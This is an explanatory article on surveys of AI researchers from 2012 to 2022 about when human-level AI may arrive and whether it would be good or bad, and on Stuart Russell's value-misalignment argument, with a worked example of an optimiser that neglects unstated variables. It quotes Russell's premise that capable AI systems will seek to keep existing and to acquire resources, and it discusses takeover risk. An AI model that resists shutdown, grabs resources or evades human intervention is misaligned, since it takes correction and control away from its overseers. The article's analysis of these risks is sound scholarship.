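# AI researcher surveys on the value-misalignment argument, 2014–2022

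## What the surveys were and why researchers were asked

Between 2012 and 2022, people who study or build artificial intelligence answered three surveys about when machines might be able to match or outdo human workers, and whether the arrival of such machines would be good or bad for humanity. The second and third surveys also included a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The passage briefly states the value-misalignment argument, which holds that a capable AI pursuing a goal that differs from what people value will produce outcomes people do not want, even if it works as designed. Respondents judged whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Their answers have drawn attention well beyond the field. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers' own account of the third survey, lists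 citations from The New York Times, The Economist, Vox and Politico.

The surveys grew out of a dispute over who was worried about advanced AI. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that people in some circles were concerned that very capable AI might come within decades and bring serious risks, while people in others ignored the subject or treated it as science fiction. The dispute intensified after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced alarm. None of those three did AI research, and a common reply was that AI researchers knew better. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a reporter questioned Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of an AI start-up, all chosen for their research records, and concluded that "genuine"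 AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered with his own list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). It included Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. He said that once famous outsiders did, people asked for real experts instead.

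Lists of names show that some researchers were worried and others were not, but they don't show how many colleagues agreed with each group. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, who led the second and third surveys, says that it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" from public statements alone.

Another reason to ask researchers was that they might know something about the future. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues were cautious about this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They conceded that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study of forecasts, but noted that long-term progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that averaging many forecasts usually beats picking one forecaster at random. Müller and Bostrom wanted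 only to gauge perceptions. A survey of perceptions can settle the dispute over who was worried even if the respondents are poor forecasters, as long as they are typical of their field.

### Polls before 2012

The oldest known poll of this kind dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, gathered ten men, most of them AI researchers, on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, whether human intellectual life would wither or flourish as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

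Michie then put the survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973. Of those who answered the takeover question, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial, with a few votes for "overwhelming". On dates, AI Impacts (2015) describes the group as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the date answers as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably head-counts.)

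The Lighthill report, a government-backed review of British AI research, was about to threaten Michie's funding. Powell suggests that this helps explain why the Como agenda, which began as a list of threats, came to also include benefits. Powell also sees a parallel between Michie's taste for quantified forecasts and the later use of expert surveys to justify attention to extreme outcomes from AI.

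Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level AI for three decades after that. Then came three conference polls, which Müller and Bostrom describe:

- In 2006 participants at Dartmouth College, where a famous 1956 workshop had launched the field, voted by wireless handset on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "never" and another 41% for more than 50 years.
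- In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialised ability. The group gave even odds of a machine doing Nobel-level research by 2045.
- In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 paper forms at a conference in Oxford. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

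The wording differed from poll to poll, so the dates are not exactly comparable. Still, the answers depended heavily on who was polled. Most of the voters at Dartmouth put human-like machines more than half a century away or ruled them out, while people at a conference about building general intelligence expected them within a few decades. Müller and Bostrom cited the narrow groups and small samples of these polls as a reason to run another survey.

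### The three surveys and their organisers

| Survey | When | Organisers | Population | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom | November 2012 to mid-2013 | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI; members of the Greek AI association; 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 |
| 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) | May–June 2016 | Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 |
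| 2022 ESPAI | June–August 2022 | Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun, AI Impacts | Authors at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 738 |

NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, and ICML are two of the leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The largest design difference between the surveys is that the first sampled invited groups, while the other two sampled researchers who had published at these conferences.

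Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after its parent faculty had frozen its hiring and declined to renew its staff's contracts. The institute studied what its members called big-picture questions, above all existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. AI became a main concern there around 2011. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. Sandberg acknowledges that the institute wanted to change minds. It favoured field-building, which includes convincing other practitioners that a new topic deserves study, and "a form of advocacy" once members thought they had an important insight.

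A survey on whether AI researchers took the risk seriously had an obvious use in that effort. Müller and Bostrom told invitees that the results would go into *Superintelligence*, and they ended their paper by arguing that the answers justified studying the impact of superintelligence "before it is too late".

AI Impacts is much smaller. Grace started it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI Impacts describes itself as part of the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and says it prioritises high-impact areas such as existential risk. Its office is in Berkeley at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to treat superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

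AI Impacts has had similar funders. The Future of Life Institute's grant record for the project lists a recommended $49,310 and includes a summary with a warning that the coming changes could be dangerous. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, the group had also received over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, both large funders of work on AI risk. The two survey teams also overlapped. Grace, Dafoe and Evans all listed an affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute on the 2017 paper that reported the 2016 survey, and its acknowledgments thank Bostrom "for inspiring this work".

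Some researchers hold this background against the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 edition after reading it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The organisers' convictions can affect who is invited, which questions are asked, how they are worded and which result leads the summary, though respondents still choose their own answers. Readers can check most of this, since both teams published their questions, Müller and Bostrom posted their raw data and AI Impacts released an anonymised dataset for 2022. The ESPAI surveys' invitations are less open to bias, because a conference's author list does not depend on whom the organisers know. Two of Müller and Bostrom's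 four groups had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted.

### Timing, outcome and argument

People who cite these surveys often conflate three questions: when advanced AI will arrive, how good or bad it will be, and whether a particular argument that it is dangerous is a good one.

Both surveys asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, but they defined it differently. For Müller and Bostrom, it meant a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They coined the term to avoid labels such as "singularity" that were associated with particular camps, and later admitted that they should have specified what "most" meant. Grace and colleagues started from that definition and made it stricter. In ESPAI, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding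 tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. A machine that did most jobs about as well as an ordinary person would meet the first definition, but would fail the second if human surgeons were still better or cheaper at a single operation. Other things being equal, the ESPAI definition should produce later dates, so a later date in 2016 than in 2012 would not by itself mean that researchers had become more sceptical.

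Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a further step, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess.

Both teams told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Because of this assumption, a researcher who thinks HLMI is two centuries away can still give disaster a high probability. The answers also don't include reasons, so a 10% probability on the worst outcome may reflect concern about misaligned goals, war or dictatorship.

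In March 2016 the AAAI sent its fellows a one-question poll on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that 80 fellows answered: 67.5% chose more than 25 years, 25% chose never, and 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years. Etzioni took this as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", while believing that the danger was real and that work on it should start early. Their objection was right, and Etzioni's published reply did not address it.

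Müller and Bostrom asked about timing and outcome, but not about arguments. The ESPAI organisers added questions about arguments. One describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and respondents say how likely they think the argument is to be "broadly correct". The Russell question is about importance rather than soundness. Respondents judge whether the argument points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is.

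A respondent could find no flaw in Russell's reasoning and still call the problem unimportant, for example because they expect ordinary engineering to solve it. Another could reject one of his premises and still think he had identified an important problem. The lowest answer, "No, not a real problem", comes closest to judging the argument itself, but a respondent who chooses it does not say which step they think fails.

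Sympathetic readers have treated respondents' ratings of the problem's importance as agreement with the argument. In a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, wrote that 70% of experts agreed with the basic argument, when they had only rated the problem at least moderately important. The organisers went further in their own summary of the 2016 results, reporting broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments", although they had not asked respondents to judge each of Russell's premises.

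### Who answers, and how the question reads

In 2016 the organisers invited 1,634 authors to take the survey. Of these, 352 answered at least part of it, a response rate of about 21%.

A low response rate causes non-response bias if the people who did not reply hold different views from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" from Müller and Bostrom because he thought any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many others declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more convinced than the field as a whole that superintelligence was coming.

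A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. The 2016 organisers tested for one by asking half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, while the second group's median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two for their headline dates.

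## The Müller–Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom end their abstract with their experts' estimate of about a one in three chance that the move to superintelligence turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The estimate is an average of 170 answers from four dissimilar groups, and it would have been much lower if the groups had replied in different proportions.

### Who received the questionnaire

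| Group | Label | Asked in | Invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2011 conference Philosophy and Theory of AI, Thessaloniki | PT-AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | AGI | December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | EETN | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
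| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | TOP100 | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The Thessaloniki participants were mostly theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims about easy progress in AI. AI Impacts' summary page, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, describes the speakers there as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others such as cognitive scientists. Participants in the Oxford meetings wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work. The Greek association admits only published researchers. For the most-cited group, Müller and Bostrom took Microsoft Academic Search's all-time citation ranking, removed authors who had died and added names to bring the list back to 100. These authors were older and more senior than the average academic, and many worked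 in the United States.

Most invitees got an email with a personal link, followed by reminders after ten and twenty days. The Greek invitations went out through the association's mailing list, so the organisers could not see which members had replied. People who belonged to more than one group received a single invitation, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answer once for each group, so the 170 answers probably came from fewer than 170 people. Of those answers, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers and 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists.

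The conference-goers knew who was writing to them, but Müller and Bostrom assume that most of the Greek researchers and most-cited authors had never heard of either of them. They attribute the gap in response rates to this difference. As a result of the gap, 115 of the 170 answers, about two thirds, came from people at meetings that one or both of them had organised or hosted.

In the invitation letter to the most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The request was sensible, but the response rate was only 31%, far short of that goal. The letter also gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, which had the word "Dangers" in its subtitle, so researchers who thought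 the subject silly could tell what kind of book their answers would serve.

### The four questions

The questionnaire fitted on one web page. After defining HLMI, Müller and Bostrom asked:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Respondents could tick any number of 17 options.
2. By what year would there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption"? Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000, or "never".
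3. If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is it that within two years, and within 30 years, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions?
4. If HLMI exists at some point, how good or bad will its overall impact on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

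Müller and Bostrom asked about approaches first because they wanted people to think about what HLMI would take before naming a date. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured a particular approach would expect HLMI sooner or later than others, but found no such pattern. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technique behind most of the progress since, which suggests that their foresight was limited. The groups differed sharply on one option, whole brain emulation (a detailed software copy of a human brain), which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors.

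### When HLMI and superintelligence would arrive

The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
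| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The groups gave surprisingly similar dates for HLMI. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, only eight to ten years before the other three groups' medians of 2048 to 2050, even though people attending a conference on building general intelligence might be expected to give much earlier dates than anyone else. The combined median was also 2040. These medians are presumably why the abstract gives "2040–2050".

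Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. Across all respondents, the dates given for a 50% chance had a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years. A few very distant dates raised both figures, since nobody could balance them with a date before 2012.

The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven respondents did so for a 50% chance, too few to matter much, but 28 did so for a 90% chance. If everyone answered, the published median of 2075 is the middle of 142 dates. Counting each "never" as later than any date would move the middle of all 170 answers to a point about 60% of the way through those dates, so the true median is probably somewhat later than 2075. Oddly, about 30 respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked about research approaches, although only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance. Most of the 30 must have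 named a year for even odds or skipped that question.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. According to the abstract, "experts expect" superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fits the combined median of 75% but overstates the view of the most-cited authors.

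Respondents were judging whether machines would surpass every human "in most professions", an easier standard than the "virtually all domains" of Bostrom's own definition. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for a 2014 online discussion of his book, spells out this wording for readers who might assume the stricter sense.

### The one-in-three headline

For the outcome question Müller and Bostrom published means, in per cent, where they had used medians for the dates:

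| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the two bad outcomes in the bottom row gives 31%, the "one in three" of the abstract. The same sum is 35% for the Thessaloniki group and 36% for the AGI group, but 19% for the Greek researchers and 21% for the most-cited authors. If each group counts according to its number of answers, the two conference groups together average about 36%:

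(43 × 35 + 72 × 36) / 115 ≈ 36

and the other two about 20%:

(26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 55 ≈ 20

The conference groups gave 68% of the answers, so the combined figure is 0.68 × 36% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 31%. For "extremely bad" alone, the conference groups average about 22% and the other two groups about 7%.

Most of the gap between 20% and 31% therefore comes from who was invited and how response rates differed between groups. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, as if all four had responded at the same rate, gives about 25% for the two bad outcomes and 12% for "extremely bad". None of these weightings is correct, because the four groups together are not a sample of any definable population. The Greek association and the most-cited authors are the better guide to the views of AI researchers in general, although they supplied only 55 answers between them.

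Even so, a 20% chance of a bad outcome and a 7% chance of an existential catastrophe are not small for people to assign to the goal of their own field. The same 55 respondents assigned about 60% to the two good outcomes.

Müller and Bostrom note the gap and describe it as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels don't fit well, since by their own account the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The two conference groups reached similar totals in different ways. The AGI participants put more than half of their probability on the two extremes, existential catastrophe and an extremely good outcome. The Thessaloniki participants spread theirs almost evenly and gave the good outcomes the lowest share of any group, 41%. They were also the most inclined to doubt that AI would progress easily, so enthusiasts who exaggerate the power of AI can't fully explain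 the higher figure.

Both groups were interested enough in AI's larger questions to attend a conference. Thinking about these questions for longer may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to attend, and a single round of answers can't show which. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* raises the same doubt about predicted dates. In a collection of public predictions, those from AGI researchers resembled the more optimistic half of AI researchers' predictions, which could reflect either selection or better knowledge of the work.

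The 31% is an average of probabilities, so it does not mean that 31% of experts expected a bad outcome. Five respondents who put 0, 0, 5, 10 and 75% on catastrophe would average 18%, although four of them thought it unlikely. The question also asked about the long-run impact of HLMI, while the abstract presents the answer as being about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. A respondent who feared permanent mass unemployment once machines could do most jobs could have put a high probability on "on balance bad" without considering superintelligence.

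### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely, or the idea confused, would be less inclined to reply. They gave the example of Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, who refused to take part and called even formulating such a questionnaire "a waste of time". If he had filled it in, he would presumably have chosen a very late date or "never". His answer to the question about HLMI's outcome is harder to guess, because respondents had to assume HLMI would exist.

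To learn the views of the majority who had not responded, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek association because they did not know who had replied. Three people answered, one from Thessaloniki and two from the most-cited list.

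The paper reports these late replies only as differences from the earlier ones, so the dates given here are calculated. On average, the two most-cited authors gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2025, 25 years before their group's median. The Thessaloniki participant gave it a 50% chance by a date between 2083 and 2103 (the two published differences don't quite agree), well after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that the sample is too small to judge confidently, but say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

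Müller and Bostrom would quite likely have found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, even if it had been justified. If two thirds of the non-respondents expected HLMI later than the typical respondent, a random sample of three would still include at least two with earlier dates about a quarter of the time. The three were also not a random sample, because 25 of the 28 did not reply even to a personal appeal, and people who answer one more email are probably more like the original respondents than someone like Dreyfus is. The comparison also covered only dates, so it is not evidence about the one-in-three figure.

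Respondents on the most-cited list gave "extremely bad" an average probability of 8%. If the 71 authors who didn't respond had all given it zero, the average for the whole list would have been about 2%. If they had answered like the AGI group, it would have been about 19%.

### How the book used the figures

In a few pages at the end of the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discussed the survey more carefully than he and Müller did in their abstract. He gave the predicted dates for all four groups. For the speed of the transition to superintelligence and for its outcomes, he reported the most-cited authors' answers beside those of the combined sample, which showed that the most-cited authors were less worried.

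His outcome chart shows what he calls renormalised medians. This means taking the middle answer for each of the five outcomes separately and then scaling the five numbers so that they add up to 100. A median takes no account of how high the highest answers are, so an outcome that a minority considers very likely looks smaller on such a chart than it would as a mean. Bostrom says in a note that the means differ significantly, and gives them for "extremely bad": 7.6% for the most-cited authors and 17.2% for everyone. (The second figure is slightly below the 18% in the paper, and closer to what the group averages imply.)

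Bostrom also disagreed with his respondents. He thought a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. But he expected superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than they did, and he considered both extreme outcomes somewhat more likely than a balanced one. He warned about small samples, selection biases and "above all" the unreliability of subjective opinions. He drew only what he called a weak conclusion: HLMI has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, the outcome could be extremely good or as bad as extinction, and the topic deserves a closer look. The survey supports this conclusion even if only the 55 answers from outside the conferences count.

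*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who shared Bostrom's concerns and ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, suspected that sampling bias made such surveys of little use for predicting dates. It also describes Müller and Bostrom's survey as probably the best available, and proposes a new one with more respondents and a higher response rate. The 2016 ESPAI had twice as many respondents but a lower response rate.

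### Etzioni's counter-poll

Oren Etzioni thought the popular fear of AI was confused because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", as though a system that is good at solving problems must also have a will of its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted the passage. He also thought the technology had a long way to go. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he noted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go, learned from 30 million positions, and that most of what people do with their intelligence does not come with so much data.

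In March 2016 he polled AAAI fellows to try to show that leading researchers agreed with him. Fellowship honours significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts, the association sent the poll to 193 fellows, and its single question quoted an older definition of superintelligence from Bostrom, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Two thirds of those who replied put superintelligence more than 25 years off, and a quarter said "never". Nobody chose the earliest option, "in the next 10 years".

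Etzioni complained that the main data on timing in *Superintelligence* came from surveys of the wrong people. His own article, according to its subtitle, gave the views of "the people who should really know". His criticism was fair for Müller and Bostrom's combined figures, since two thirds of those answers came from two groups of conference attendees. He also had a better sample of eminent researchers, with 80 replies and a response rate of 41%, compared with 29 replies and a rate of 29% for Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited authors.

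Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had also asked people who should know. They pointed to the most-cited authors, more than half of whom gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That group's 21% average therefore did not come only from a few very worried people. But "more than half" of 29 people may be as few as 15, and some of their 15% may have gone to "on balance bad", which is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. Still, Bostrom's survey asked these authors about harm, which Etzioni's did not.

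The two polls were also closer on dates than Etzioni suggested. The median most-cited author gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, and even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. The polls differed most clearly in how many respondents said "never". A quarter of Etzioni's fellows did, against 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents when asked about a 50% chance of HLMI. Part of this gap may come from the definitions, since Etzioni's poll asked about a machine that outdid the best humans in wisdom and social skills as well as at work.

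Etzioni concluded from these dates that AI is no threat, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already argued for starting safety work early. It predicted HLMI later than most AI scientists did, but said that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that is right, a danger 40 years away may already be urgent.

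A distant date for human-level AI would be reassuring if people could count on a warning and enough time to act on it. Etzioni later argued that they could. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he expected certain achievements, such as self-driving cars and AI doctors, to come well before human-level AI and serve as warnings, like canaries collapsing in a coal mine, leaving ample time to design reliable off-switches. This argument is much better than the one from dates alone, but it depends on a long gap between the warning signs and human-level AI. The post's objection is that even a modest chance of a short gap is a reason to prepare before the first warning sign appears.

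Dafoe and Russell gave their own reason for not relying on advance notice. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote can't show how often experts make this mistake, but it is a reason not to treat the matter as settled because a quarter of fellows said "never".

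In a conciliatory published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his poll had supplied. Dafoe and Russell thought the case for concern rested on an argument, not on any forecast of dates. In their view, the danger comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. Neither Etzioni nor Müller and Bostrom had asked the people they polled about that argument.

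## Russell's argument and the question built on it

In 2016 and 2022, the ESPAI organisers showed respondents a passage of about 170 words that Russell had written in 2014 for Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays. They then asked three questions about the problem he described.

### From Edge comment to survey item

Russell was replying to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who thought that public alarm about AI was a kind of religious mythology. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly and kill people. He argued that it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI system sent them out, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", the device that acts on the physical world. He thought people who worried about the algorithm were avoiding the harder political problem of how to stop anyone doing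 harm with such devices.

Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", opens with the Rutherford and Szilard anecdote that he and Dafoe used against Etzioni two years later. Russell admitted that the story does not prove AI will end the world. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a news item from CSER, a Cambridge centre on existential risk that he advised, he wrote that "there is no need for a proof", only a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility. He complained that many other contributors had answered weak arguments, such as that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and had ignored better ones from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

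The survey excerpt begins where Russell summarises the better arguments. The main worry, he writes, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means the expected utility of the results. Two numbered premises follow:

1. The machine's utility function may not match human values perfectly, and those values are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

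Russell then claims that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The organisers kept this part almost word for word. They inserted "[with highly advanced AI]" into the first sentence and cut a clause in which Russell presumes that a human designer specifies the utility function. They also stopped at King Midas, so respondents did not see three points from the rest of the comment:

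- A highly capable decision maker can have "an irreversible impact on humanity", especially if the internet connects it to most of the world's infrastructure.
- The field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".
- Researchers will need to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among people.

The first omission probably matters most. "Highly undesirable" is the strongest description of the outcome left in the excerpt, so respondents could agree with it without having a catastrophe in mind. The missing sentence is also the closest Russell came to answering Lanier, since a system with access to most infrastructure already has plenty of actuators. Leaving out the new goal for the field made the excerpt easier to accept, because respondents did not have to endorse a research programme along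 with the argument. CSER had presented that programme as the newsworthy part, reporting that Russell encouraged researchers to rethink the goals of their research.

### A utility function that leaves something out

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a better outcome. To rate an action, the machine multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

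expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

An action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. In Russell's sense, a more capable machine is one that finds actions with higher expected utility. The calculation doesn't test whether the utility function is right, so a more capable machine with a faulty function will get more of the wrong thing.

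The first premise is modest, since it requires only that the function "may" fail to match human values "perfectly". Few people would claim that they could write down everything humanity cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call a complete specification impractical, if not impossible. They compare the problem to contracts, which economists have long known to be incomplete because of drafting costs, mistakes and enforcement problems. A critic could accept the premise but object that a small mismatch need not do much harm, since people get by with incomplete contracts all the time.

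Another common objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. That is probably true, but Russell's premise is about what the machine optimises, which can differ from what it knows. For example, a chess program that could tell its opponent was hoping for a draw would still play to win.

Some respondents to the 2016 survey thought that public fears about AI rested on misunderstandings, and 74 of them described the most important ones. AI Impacts sorted these answers and found that six mentioned people expecting AI to be human-like or sentient, and five mentioned people thinking it would go outside its programming. Russell's argument needs neither assumption, because it describes a machine that has no feelings and pursues exactly the objective it was given.

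The phrase "utility function" also raises a more technical objection. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so there may be no single function for a machine to match, and engineers do not write a complete one into a modern AI system. This makes the premise less precise but hardly less plausible. The premise requires only that the system pursues some things and neglects others that people care about, and a goal learned from examples can leave things out just as a written one can.

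### Optimising *k* of *n* variables

Suppose people have 10 units of some resource to split between two things, x and y, and they value the result at √(xy). They need some of both, and the best split is 5 of each, which is worth √25 = 5. They then build a machine and tell it to maximise x. In Russell's terms, *n* is 2 and *k* is 1.

| Units of x | Units of y | Value to people, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
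| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The machine chooses 10 for x and 0 for y, which is worth nothing to people. It empties y only because every unit left there could have gone into x. If the split starts at 2 and 8, the machine's first three steps make people better off, and anyone judging it by its early results would approve. The last step alone destroys 3 of the 5 units of value that people could have had.

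This result depends on several conditions. There has to be a trade-off between x and y. If they drew on separate stocks, the machine could maximise x and leave y alone. The machine also has to push x to its maximum. If people told it to stop once x reached 6, they would get √24, or about 4.9, almost as good as the best split. The result also requires that nobody can step in, since a person who watched y shrink could halt the machine at 5 and 5. Finally, people have to care about more than the total, x + y, or 10 and 0 would suit them as well as 5 and 5.

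Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of the claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. A constraint forces trade-offs between the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score, either to the highest attainable value or, if there is none, without limit. They show when pursuing any such objective must eventually drive the person's utility below any given level. The condition is, roughly, that unlimited gains on some attributes can never make up for unlimited losses on others. The neglected attributes must also be able to fall far enough.

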